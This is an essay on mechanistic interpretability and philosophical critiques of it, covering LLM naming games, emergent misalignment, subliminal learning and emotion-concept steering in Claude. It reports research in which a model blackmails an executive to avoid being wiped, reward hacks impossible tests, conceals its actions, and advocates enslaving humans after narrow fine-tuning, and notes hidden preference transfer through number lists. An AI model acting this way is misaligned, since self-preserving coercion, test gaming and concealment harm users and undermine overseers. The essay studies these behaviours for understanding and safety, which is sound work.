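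The group's choice could differ sharply from its members' first choices. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen groups and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups settled on "his". *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the recorded probabilities to study how the pattern of connections between agents affects the outcome.

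In their first study, Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote that collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". This is true if we analyze only an agent's first choice. But the table of 1,365 memories came from probing one model by itself, and the table and the rules of the game were enough to predict what groups would do.

One network's parameters still don't determine a group's convention. Claude groups settled on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14, with the same parameters every time. A researcher who knew every parameter would also need to know what happened in a run to say which letter its agents agreed on. The researcher could probably identify the letter from one agent's activations late in the run, because the agent's prompt lists its last five interactions. So the constitutive claim is false of this convention, while the evidential claim is true.

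An interpretability researcher would also find the explanation incomplete. The table shows how Llama responds to each memory but not why its responses favour M. Explaining that would require finding the circuits involved. Nobody could make such a table for the speakers of English, so although the game shows that a convention can have a causal explanation, it doesn't show that researchers could produce one for an ordinary word.

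### Agreement and correctness

Critics can accept all of this and reply that explaining how a group came to agree doesn't determine what is correct. Suppose a Claude group has settled on M and one agent outputs Q. The recorded probabilities would explain this output and show it was unlikely, but an unlikely output needn't be a mistake. The score doesn't identify a mistake either, because the agent that output M also loses 50 points.

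One answer is that for a simple convention, the correct thing to do is whatever the group does. When six committed agents switch a Llama 3 group of 48 from M to Q, Q becomes correct, and a full causal account of the group includes everything that made it correct. This view is plausible for driving on the left, and perhaps for calling birds penguins. It is much less plausible for "plus", because it implies that a group that agrees can never be wrong. If everyone in a community made the same mistake in adding 68 and 57, the answer would still be 125.

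Someone who emphasises interaction would say that correctness depends on how people correct one another, and a wide mechanism could include those corrections. The naming game contains nothing quite like them. When two Llama 3.1 agents failed to match in their first interaction, each nearly always changed to the other's letter in the next, so neither had corrected the other. Researchers could build a richer game in which agents object to one another's words and defend their own. A causal account of that game would describe which agents objected to what, and which objections worked.

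A mechanistic explanation wouldn't determine which objections to a word's use were right, but causal accounts of human language don't either. A historian can explain how "nice" went from meaning "foolish" to meaning "pleasant", and why people who objected to the new use failed to stop it, but that doesn't show they were wrong to object.

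## Association, emotion and ideology in what a model means

People also connect words for reasons that have little to do with agreed usage or inference. Words can bring other words to mind, carry praise or insult, and make a social arrangement look like a fact of nature. Some critics think mechanistic interpretability can't deal with this side of meaning because it treats a language model as a reasoning system with clearly defined concepts. Several recent experiments test this criticism using associations that nobody could have reached by reasoning.

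### Four kinds of irrational factor

Critics tend to run four things together here:

- Association without inference. "Salt" brings "pepper" to mind, though nothing about salt implies anything about pepper.
- Emotional charge. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same person with the same spending habits, but only one is a compliment.
- Ideology that hides social relations. "Coffee has gone up" makes a price sound like something that coffee does by itself, and leaves out the people who grow, ship and sell it.
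- Unconscious desire. Freud's example was the president of a parliament who opened a session by declaring it closed. Freud thought he wished it were over.

Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. Counting which words occur together would reveal the link between salt and pepper. A critic has to know about the coffee trade to show that a remark about coffee prices hides something. A slip of the tongue can reveal a desire only if the speaker has desires.

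### Chains of association and the commodity

In an essay in The Ideas Letter, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht argue that chatbots respond to a prompt by producing ideas adjacent to it, whether or not a causal connection underlies the association. Their example is Allan Brooks, a father in Toronto with an interest in science. Over a three-week conversation with ChatGPT, he came to believe that he had invented a new field of mathematics, "chronoarithmics". It began when he remarked that pi seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT told him he had found a deep tension between mathematics and physical reality. The mathematician Terence Tao told the New York Times that the reply blurred the technical and informal meanings of the same words.

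The essay connects this with the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that in human affairs "everything is correlated with everything". Anyone who looks for a link between two things will find one and can build a story on it. Scientists use experiments and instruments to restrict the next step in a chain of thought, whereas a chatbot keeps supplying steps that feel like discoveries. Weatherby and his co-authors accept that ChatGPT flattered Brooks but consider association the deeper problem.

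They also make a charge about ideology. Marx argued that under capitalism, relations between people who work for one another appear as relations between the things they exchange. In the 1920s the philosopher György Lukács developed this into a theory of reification, in which human work becomes an object that can be bought and sold. According to the essay, language models extend this process to language, since they turn enormous amounts of human writing into a service that companies sell on demand. Disbelief might help with an idea like IQ, but disbelieving a particular answer from a model doesn't help, because the forming of ideas in general has become a commodity. The authors think the remedy has to be political.

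No experiment on a network could confirm or refute this claim, because it is about how people produce, sell and use text. For the same reason, it doesn't show that a model lacks concepts. Even if the claim is true, researchers can still investigate what is inside the network.

### Whose unconscious it would be

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan said that the unconscious is structured like a language, and several writers have applied the slogan to language models. They disagree about whose unconscious is involved. The philosopher Alenka Zupančič asks whether people who uploaded so much of their discourse also uploaded their own unconscious, which is at work in it. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) attributes to Possati the view that the unconscious involved is mainly a projection of the human one, and an algorithm is a distorted mirror of its creators. The paper itself holds that a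 model's architecture generates an unconscious of its own.

Others are more cautious. In *Structured like a language model*, Magee, Arora and Munn treat models as "automated subjects", but present this as a deliberate fiction that gives researchers another way to analyse bias and harm. *The extimate core of understanding* finds that models reproduce the associations of metaphor and metonymy, and compares their language with Lacan's account of psychosis. Paul Hoard, whom Slavoj Žižek quotes in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, says chatbots answer from the position of established knowledge, which Lacan called the university discourse. That fits the Brooks case rather well, because the replies sounded like an expert's.

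*The Algorithmic Unconscious* claims that a model is opaque to itself and cannot become conscious of what was unconscious, which a patient in analysis can do, at least in principle. This is the easiest claim here to compare with evidence. Claude's false account of how it adds two numbers is an example of this opacity. But researchers did find out how Claude adds, so the process isn't opaque to everyone.

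An unconscious in Freud's sense also requires more than opacity. Freud was interested in wishes that people keep out of awareness because the wishes are unwelcome. People can't report how their eyes detect edges, but repression isn't the reason. To find a Freudian unconscious in a model, researchers would need evidence of something like a wish and of something that keeps it out of the model's own reports.

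### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, answered with code that had security holes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't arise when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

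In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They first reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice in eight areas, such as health and personal finance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model they had trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

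They then compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 features whose activation had increased, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they labelled "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comic villain, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

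Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones, while learning to predict text. In their explanation, fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen a bad character, because such a character is likely to give bad advice, and the model then takes on the character's other habits too.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to an erosion of the model's earlier alignment training. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training. They also reversed the effect easily, reducing the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% with fewer than 200 examples of secure code.

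Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four openly available models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of the test questions. The researchers also fine-tuned models on harmless advice for comparison, and steering one of these with a single feature raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%. They had chosen which features to steer partly by their labels, so they also tested 50 random features per model from the same pool. In the three models for which they report averages, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, while the chosen features averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. Only a fifth of the candidate features had any such effect, so the labels were useful but far from reliable.

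To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for texts that activate them. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did. So a subject's association with villains isn't enough to cause misbehavior, and the form or phrasing of the text matters too.

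It is debatable how irrational this is. In one sense the model has only learned an association, because a security hole in a Python program is no reason to want humans enslaved. But it may also have made a fairly sensible inference about what sort of character writes such code, and then imitated that character. Anyone who found out that a programmer had secretly sabotaged a client's software would have good reason to distrust his financial advice. The educational examples support this interpretation, because writing insecure code at a teacher's request is not a sign of bad character.

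### Number strings that pass on a preference

No inference of this kind is available in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any continuation that contains something other than numbers and separators.
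4. Researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that one Qwen model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and in 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference, chose cats 2.9% of the time.

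Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started training from different random values. Their theoretical explanation was that if teacher and student share their initial parameters, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that transfer doesn't require shared initial parameters. They ran thousands of trials with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and counted how often a student gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control student did.

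| Teacher and student | Trials above every control | Median gain in those trials (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these counts are well above chance. But transfer is much weaker between different models, which would explain why earlier experiments missed it.

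Nief and colleagues think the phenomenon is fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They found that transfer peaked at some sizes of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. One student trained with a prompt that begins "You are Qwen" mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its parameters, so LoRA isn't essential. But the sensitivity to context is a good reason to doubt that the student has simply come to love wolves.

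Two papers partly explain the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that a student trained on a steered teacher's output learns the direction used to steer the teacher, even when the trait never appears in what the student writes. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a hidden direction from very noisy evidence, which would explain why demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples.

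### Whether the numbers mean anything

A teacher model with a preference for cats produces slightly different numbers from a model without one, so the numbers carry information about the preference, as smoke carries information about fire. It doesn't follow that they mean anything about cats. A student model trained on the numbers can pick up a preference that depends on which teacher produced them, not on what the numbers mean.

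A result from Tang and colleagues supports this comparison. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing each number independently at random with those frequencies, which removed the original order. In Pythia models, the new lists still produced between 40% and 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments with larger chatbots, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so order evidently matters in some models. But at least in Pythia, much of the preference passed through the relative frequency of numbers, which is unlikely to express a sentence about cats.

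Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that something represents information only if a person or a process of selection gave it the job of carrying that information. Neither gave the numbers this job, so calling them a code that similar models share doesn't make them representations. If an engineer deliberately picked number lists to plant a preference, the lists would have that function, and the engineer could use them as a secret code. Nief and colleagues mention this kind of misuse as a danger.

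Once the direction that the student learns makes it praise cats in answer to a question, there is as good a reason to say the direction is about cats as to say the Golden Gate Bridge feature is about the bridge. The student has learned a state with content from data that had none, just as a blow to the head can give someone a false memory.

The content transmitted between models may also be simpler than a thought. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method worked in only one of the four models it tested, and in none for the claim "AI is superior to humans". That claim relates two things, whereas a preference for cats only requires making one word more likely. The paper also proposes a stronger method intended to overcome the problem, so the failure doesn't establish a limit in principle.

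### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed study of emotional charge inside a model is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word in which a character feels that emotion. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

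To check that these directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary, they varied one number in an otherwise fixed message, such as the dose of Tylenol a user had taken for back pain. The activations changed as the dose became dangerous.

The researchers next tested whether the directions affect what the model does. In one experiment, the model played an assistant that learns from company emails that an executive may be about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 72% of trials when the researchers pushed its activations slightly towards "desperate", and in none when they pushed them equally far towards "calm". In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed impossible tests, and the researchers measured how often it reward hacked, which means passing the tests by a trick that defeats their purpose. The rate rose from about 5% with a strong push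 away from "desperate" to about 70% with an equally strong push towards it.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything. The term is a claim that the patterns affect what the model does, and the researchers have good evidence for it. The essay in The Ideas Letter argues that even this is confused, because nobody would say a novel creates functional emotions. But researchers can strengthen one of these patterns and change what the model does next, and no part of a novel can be strengthened to change what happens in the next chapter.

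Their results are also relevant to the case of Allan Brooks. In one test, a user says that his paintings predict the future and asks what the model thinks. Claude normally suggests, politely, that he is remembering the hits and forgetting the misses. When it is pushed towards "loving", it tells him that artists often see what's coming. The user's message is the same both times, and the ideas adjacent to it presumably are too. This suggests that flattery matters more in such conversations than Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht allow, though Brooks was using a different company's model.

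The main challenge to the study concerns its labels. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the directions may stand for situations that people describe in emotional language. The "desperate" direction, for example, might track having few options left. Peiris notes that pushing the model towards "desperate" made it cheat on the coding task without any sign of desperation in its text. In Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, pushing the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and pushing it towards "perfectionist", a trait rather than an emotion, reduced them much as "paranoid" did.

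The first point isn't very strong, since people can be quietly desperate, and in the blackmail test the same push did make the model's reasoning frantic. The point about perfectionism is harder to answer. Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic's report analyses these episodes with sparse autoencoder features but reports no emotion measurements. If the emotion directions were inactive while the concealment features were strongly active, something other than emotion would be driving the most worrying behaviour.

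Other evidence doesn't settle the question. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) studied the arrangement of emotions in a Gemma model, but it did no steering and used stories that Claude had written, so its results concern emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another possibility, which other researchers call lexical mediation. The words models use to refuse requests tend to be negative and unexcited, so steering along an emotional dimension may change how often a model refuses just by making those words more or less likely. If something similar happened with "desperate", the experiment would have changed the model's conduct only by changing its vocabulary.

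### Causes without reasons

Whatever the right labels are, these experiments answer the complaint that mechanistic methods presuppose a rational system. Researchers found that a character, a frequency of numbers or an emotional direction can change a model's behavior without being a reason for it, and the methods would have worked equally well on a completely unreasonable model.

Mechanistic explanations tell us much less about what an association means to a reader than about why the model produces a word. Pushing Claude towards "desperate" makes the word "bankrupt" more likely. To a lawyer, "bankrupt" is a legal status, but it may bring back painful memories for someone who has lost a business. The experiment doesn't explain why the word has that effect.

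They also don't explain why a society connects bankruptcy with despair. The reason presumably involves debt laws and how people treat those who can't pay. Tracing a feature to its sources, as Vetter and colleagues did with their web documents, widens the mechanism and is progress, but it stops at the texts. A critic of ideology wants to know who wrote them, in what circumstances, and whose interests the connection serves.

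Irrationality is a more serious problem for methods that ascribe beliefs and goals to a model, such as David Chalmers's proposal to look for propositional attitudes. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. The speaker accepts sentences based on what his words mean and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If he accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining, but only if he is usually right about the weather. Davidson concluded that interpreters have to assume that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, an assumption called the principle of charity.

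Even the emotion study assumes, a little charitably, that the model's preferences are consistent. To measure Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of 64 activities, then gave each activity a single score, like a chess rating. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the calculation would still produce scores, which would hide the inconsistency. The scores do seem to track something real, since pushing the model towards "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average.

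In a 1982 essay, Davidson described irrationality as one mental state causing another without being a reason for it. He suggested, with some credit to Freud, that a mind can have partly independent parts, each fairly coherent. This picture of a divided mind fits emergent misalignment quite well. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that OpenAI had trained to give bad answers. An interpreter could apply the principle of charity to that persona and to the ordinary assistant separately, and get two sensible sets of goals instead of one contradictory set.

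Dividing the model up this way doesn't help with the student that favours wolves. It is hard to think of a coherent character whose fondness for wolves mostly disappears when nobody calls it Qwen, so an interpreter who relies on charity has little basis for interpreting the student. Nief and colleagues studied similar preferences, for cats and eagles, without relying on charity. When they switched off the trained add-on at the word "Qwen" alone, most of the preference went away.

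## How much interpretability researchers claim to explain

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much their explanations should cover. Some want to explain how a network computes its outputs, while others mainly want explanations that help people predict and control it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to keep a running list of what a system believes and wants. The critics' arguments succeed against only some of these aims.

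"Reify This", an essay in The Ideas Letter, compares feature labels with IQ. Searches for the essay turn up no direct reply from interpretability researchers, though one may exist under another title. Their side of the argument therefore has to come from what they wrote for other purposes.

### Explaining the computation

The most modest aim is to explain how a network gets from its input to its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such an explanation behaviourally faithful if it predicts the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. For example, one small network adds numbers modulo 113 by combining angles. An explanation that said it adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 when the total is 113 or more would predict nearly all of its answers but get the method wrong.

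An explanation of this kind covers only what causes a model to produce one word rather than another, so neither the twin models nor the role of communities in meaning undermines it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such explanations leave things out. People mostly deal with systems, which combine the network with software, tools and sometimes other models, and "only systems behave". A feature inside the model might only point to a process outside it. For instance, if a bank's chatbot looks up balances in a database, its model may have a feature for whatever the database returns, and researchers who studied only the model couldn't tell what that was. Low-level explanations may also fail to provide high-level ones. It isn't generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics, and a complete account of circuits might similarly leave a social scientist's questions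 unanswered.

They also call interpretability a "fundamentally socio-technical problem" and want more help from the social sciences in finding out which explanations people can understand. This differs from the view of the critics Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, who think social life is part of what needs explaining.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that some of the field's unsolved problems are philosophical. They include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so this is hardly a fringe view.

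Chris Olah said at the Vatican launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI that his team finds internal states in models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and added, "I don't know what that means" (Olah 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He treated how models work as a question for mathematics, programming and science, and what character they should have as a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large.

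Weatherby and his co-authors quote this admission in The Ideas Letter but aren't reassured by it. They object that Olah passes over a more basic problem, the disagreement between labs about internal representations and how to find them. They describe the field fairly, but researchers can disagree about what an internal state represents and still agree that strengthening it makes a model more likely to blackmail someone.

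### What "fear" and "deception" commit a researcher to

Researchers who use the word "fear" can hardly claim to be explaining only a computation. The label might name something the model represents, something it does, or a condition it is in. Chalmers raises a similar doubt about a sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. People can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so a feature that is active when the model flatters may reflect a habit rather than a concept the model has.

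For emotions, the first reading is the safest, because Anthropic's researchers derived their emotion directions from stories in which characters feel the emotions. "Functionally mirror" adds the claim that the states affect the model's behaviour somewhat as emotions affect people's. The steering experiments are good evidence of an effect. The added claim is still causal, so Olah can make it without contradicting his statement that he doesn't know what the states mean. But many listeners will probably think he is describing a condition the model is in.

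"Deception" is a harder case, because the usual definition refers to intentions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard philosophical view that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, and to lie is to assert something one doesn't believe. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can involve false statements without lying. So to identify a circuit for deception, a researcher who finds one that makes a model output false sentences must also show that the model has something like an intention and, for lying, a belief. It is highly controversial whether any model has either.

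Williams and colleagues point out that lowering the standard for deception would defeat the purpose of looking for it inside a model. Researchers hope to catch deception this way because they think it depends on internal states. If a model counted as deceptive whenever it kept giving answers that users predictably misinterpret, a record of its answers and their effects on users would be enough to identify deception.

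They also imagine three circuits that withhold information. The first hides from regulators that the model can produce malware. The second suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Standard methods might flag all three as the same deceptive mechanism. By the definition above, the address and chest-pain circuits may not be deceptive, since they need not lead anyone to believe something false. The malware circuit is worse partly because regulators have a right to know what it hides, which is a matter of law and ethics.

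The modest aim therefore suits a circuit for addition much better than one for deception. Researchers who call a circuit deceptive are making an evidential claim, that the model's internals reveal what it believes and intends, and they have to defend that claim.

Williams and colleagues think researchers and philosophers should work on such questions together, and they give examples where this has helped. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes of this kind generalised poorly, and objected that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation and intervened on the activations to address the objection about use.

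Research on introspection developed in a similar way. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate, but a model can give accurate reports because its training data describes similar systems. Later researchers therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. An Anthropic study then looked for introspection more directly, by altering a model's internal states. According to Lederman and Mahowald, it showed that the model could detect a change, but not that it had direct access to what the altered state was about. Olah's speech also mentions "evidence of introspection", but a model that can detect only that its state has changed can't report what the state means.

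### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers prefer to ask what an explanation is good for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a neural network can be interpreted only at some scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a chatbot, but guaranteeing its safety requires a much more exact one. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took a pragmatic position in a late 2025 statement.

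Williams and colleagues apply the same idea to features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is correct, and the best choice depends on what they want to find out. If networks are similar, it is not a problem that a small autoencoder finds one feature for San Francisco and a large one finds eleven. We should judge each set of features by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

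A researcher who picks a set of features because it is useful avoids part of the charge of reification, since they don't have to believe that the model contains exactly those concepts. But usefulness alone is a poor defence against the comparison with IQ, because a measurement can be useful and still mislead people about what it measures. IQ scores can help predict how well children do at school, but Gould objected to what psychometricians concluded from them.

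An engineer can turn down the disputed "desperate" direction in Claude to prevent blackmail without knowing whether it represents an emotion or having few options left. But if she then assumes that pushing the model towards happiness will make it safer still, she may be badly wrong, because pushing Claude Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased its destructive actions. Pragmatic researchers therefore can't ignore what a feature represents, since a wrong label eventually leads to wrong predictions.

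Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine this pragmatism with the view that a trained network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Both positions can hold, because there could be many accurate ways to summarise one computation. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one natural set of parts. If they are right, it may be impossible to say whether a model really has a concept without first specifying what the answer will be used for.

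### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers thinks researchers would learn too little from a list of the concepts active in a model. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Believing that banks often deny loans to a certain group is also very different from having this as a goal. He argues that researchers need to identify the model's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending, each directed at a proposition, for example that it is hot outside.

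He proposes a system for thought logging, which would take the facts about an AI system's computation and list its attitudes over time. His miniature example is a program playing chess. In slightly different words, its log would be:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win this game |
| Judgement, with 80% confidence | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
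| Action | Queen to f8 |

A complete log of a system's attitudes would probably be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would restrict the log to judgements that are currently active, or to the most important attitudes. He also wants it to record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it, and he expects all of this to take decades.

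The idea comes from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson's version allowed only facts about behaviour. Chalmers replaces the physical facts about Karl with computational facts about a network, including its weights, activations and history, and adds relevant facts about its environment. His is the most ambitious of these proposals, and even he doesn't claim that a network's internals are enough.

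To turn these facts into a log, researchers would also need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers thinks most such theories rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both, which are the first two of Harding's criteria for representation. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for addition or democracy, which don't cause activity in any simple way. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. Nobody has a complete theory that combines the two, and a log can be only as reliable as the theory behind it. The critics could accept the whole proposal and argue that the right theory will refer to communities. Chalmers says that "+" might mean addition because of the way a community uses it.

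#### Handling facts outside the system

Chalmers accepts that externalism is a difficulty, and suggests three ways to handle it:

1. Give the logging system facts about the environment. It isn't obvious in advance which facts it needs or how to specify them, and some may be unknown.
2. Log only narrow content, the kind that depends on internal states alone.
3. Use environmental facts where they are available and fall back on descriptions elsewhere, writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

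Only the second option is close to a constitutive claim, though it is debatable whether narrow content is about anything. The other two are evidential claims, in which the internals are one source of evidence among several.

The third option is sensible and works for the twin models, since the same entry would be correct for both. But it isn't obvious where "here" is for a model that runs in Virginia and answers a question from Lagos. Descriptions can also be wrong. Burge's patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, so a log that replaced "arthritis" with his own description of the disease might describe something that doesn't exist. "Whatever doctors call arthritis" would be more accurate, but then the entry refers to a community.

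#### What a log could include now

Existing methods produce only fragments of a log of a model's thoughts. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-J represents that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the tower's name in the input, which stopped the model from answering "Paris", then restored the original activations at different places to see which brought the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer were especially important. By adjusting that layer, they could make the model place the tower in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which would be strange if it believed the tower was in Rome.

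Other researchers trained probes to identify the names and countries in a text and to detect which name goes with which country. Combining the probes' outputs gives propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." This works for a small artificial world with a fixed range of facts. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody thought to look for, but no autoencoder could have a feature for every proposition. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning in sentences, but Chalmers notes that this written reasoning is often inaccurate about the model's actual reasons. None of these methods is much good yet at finding a model's goals.

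Chalmers defines attitudes broadly enough for a thermostat to have them, which avoids the objection that models have no minds and so have nothing to log. On his definition, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be at 70. The definition is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a system will do, but it makes the log less helpful for finding lies, because it is doubtful that having goals in this broad sense is enough for an intention to deceive.

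Chalmers suggests that when a system's verdict depends on the prompt, it is making different judgements at different times. By the same reasoning, a log for the student model that favours wolves could record a preference for them under one prompt and no preference under another. Both entries might be accurate, but they wouldn't explain why the preference depends on the prompt.

### Content as a gloss

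One can also agree with the critics that meaning isn't in the network but deny that this is a problem. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a similar view about cognitive science. On her account, a computational theory explains a capacity by specifying the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Scientists add a gloss, which describes what the mechanism's states represent in the outside world, to connect the computation with the task they set out to explain.

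The network that adds modulo 113 fits this view well. Researchers say that it adds numbers, but someone with a 113-hour clock could say that it predicts where the hand will point. Both descriptions fit everything the network does, and its activations are the same whichever one we choose.

Someone who applied Egan's view to language models would give up the constitutive claim and keep the causal one. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a comment on a direction, chosen to help people follow what the model is doing. The charge of reification would then mostly not apply, since nobody would be saying that the model contains a concept.

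The drawback is that whether a model has made a mistake also depends on the gloss. This may be acceptable for arithmetic, because researchers already had to rely on arithmetic to say which of GPT-J's answers were wrong. It is harder to accept for deception, because if a model's beliefs and intentions were only a gloss, two investigators with different purposes could reach opposite verdicts on whether it had lied without either being mistaken.

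Williams and colleagues take a middle position by distinguishing the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, and the content is what it represents, such as a bridge. Researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to talk as if the bridge itself were somewhere in the layers. On this account, only vehicles have causal effects, and their content makes sense of why they interact as they do. This account gives content a larger role than Egan's does, while still allowing it to depend on the world outside the network.

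### Adding what is outside the network

Other researchers accept that studying the inside of a network isn't enough and propose looking beyond it. The most natural addition is training history. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular document had more or less weight in its training. Vetter and colleagues searched web documents for the origins of features connected with misalignment. This research is still causal, and it begins to explain where a model's associations come from.

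Whether a mechanistic explanation explains content depends on the theory of content. In teleosemantics, a state's content depends partly on its history, which for a neural network includes training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast mechanistic explanations with ones that appeal to purpose, which seems to rule out teleosemantic content even if researchers include the training. But defenders of teleosemantics analyse purpose as a history of selection, which is a chain of causes, so they could probably restate their explanations to meet the requirement that mechanistic explanations be causal.

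Williams and colleagues also argue that the usual contrast between studying a model's mechanisms and studying its behaviour is misleading. Researchers have to observe behaviour to find out what needs explaining, and doing so helps them choose between possible mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at unusual cases and at how a model's performance breaks down, because different algorithms fail differently. GPT-J's tendency to be wrong by exactly ten is a good example.

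Observing a model in many settings would also help with words such as "watchers", but a list of uses doesn't show which are mistakes.

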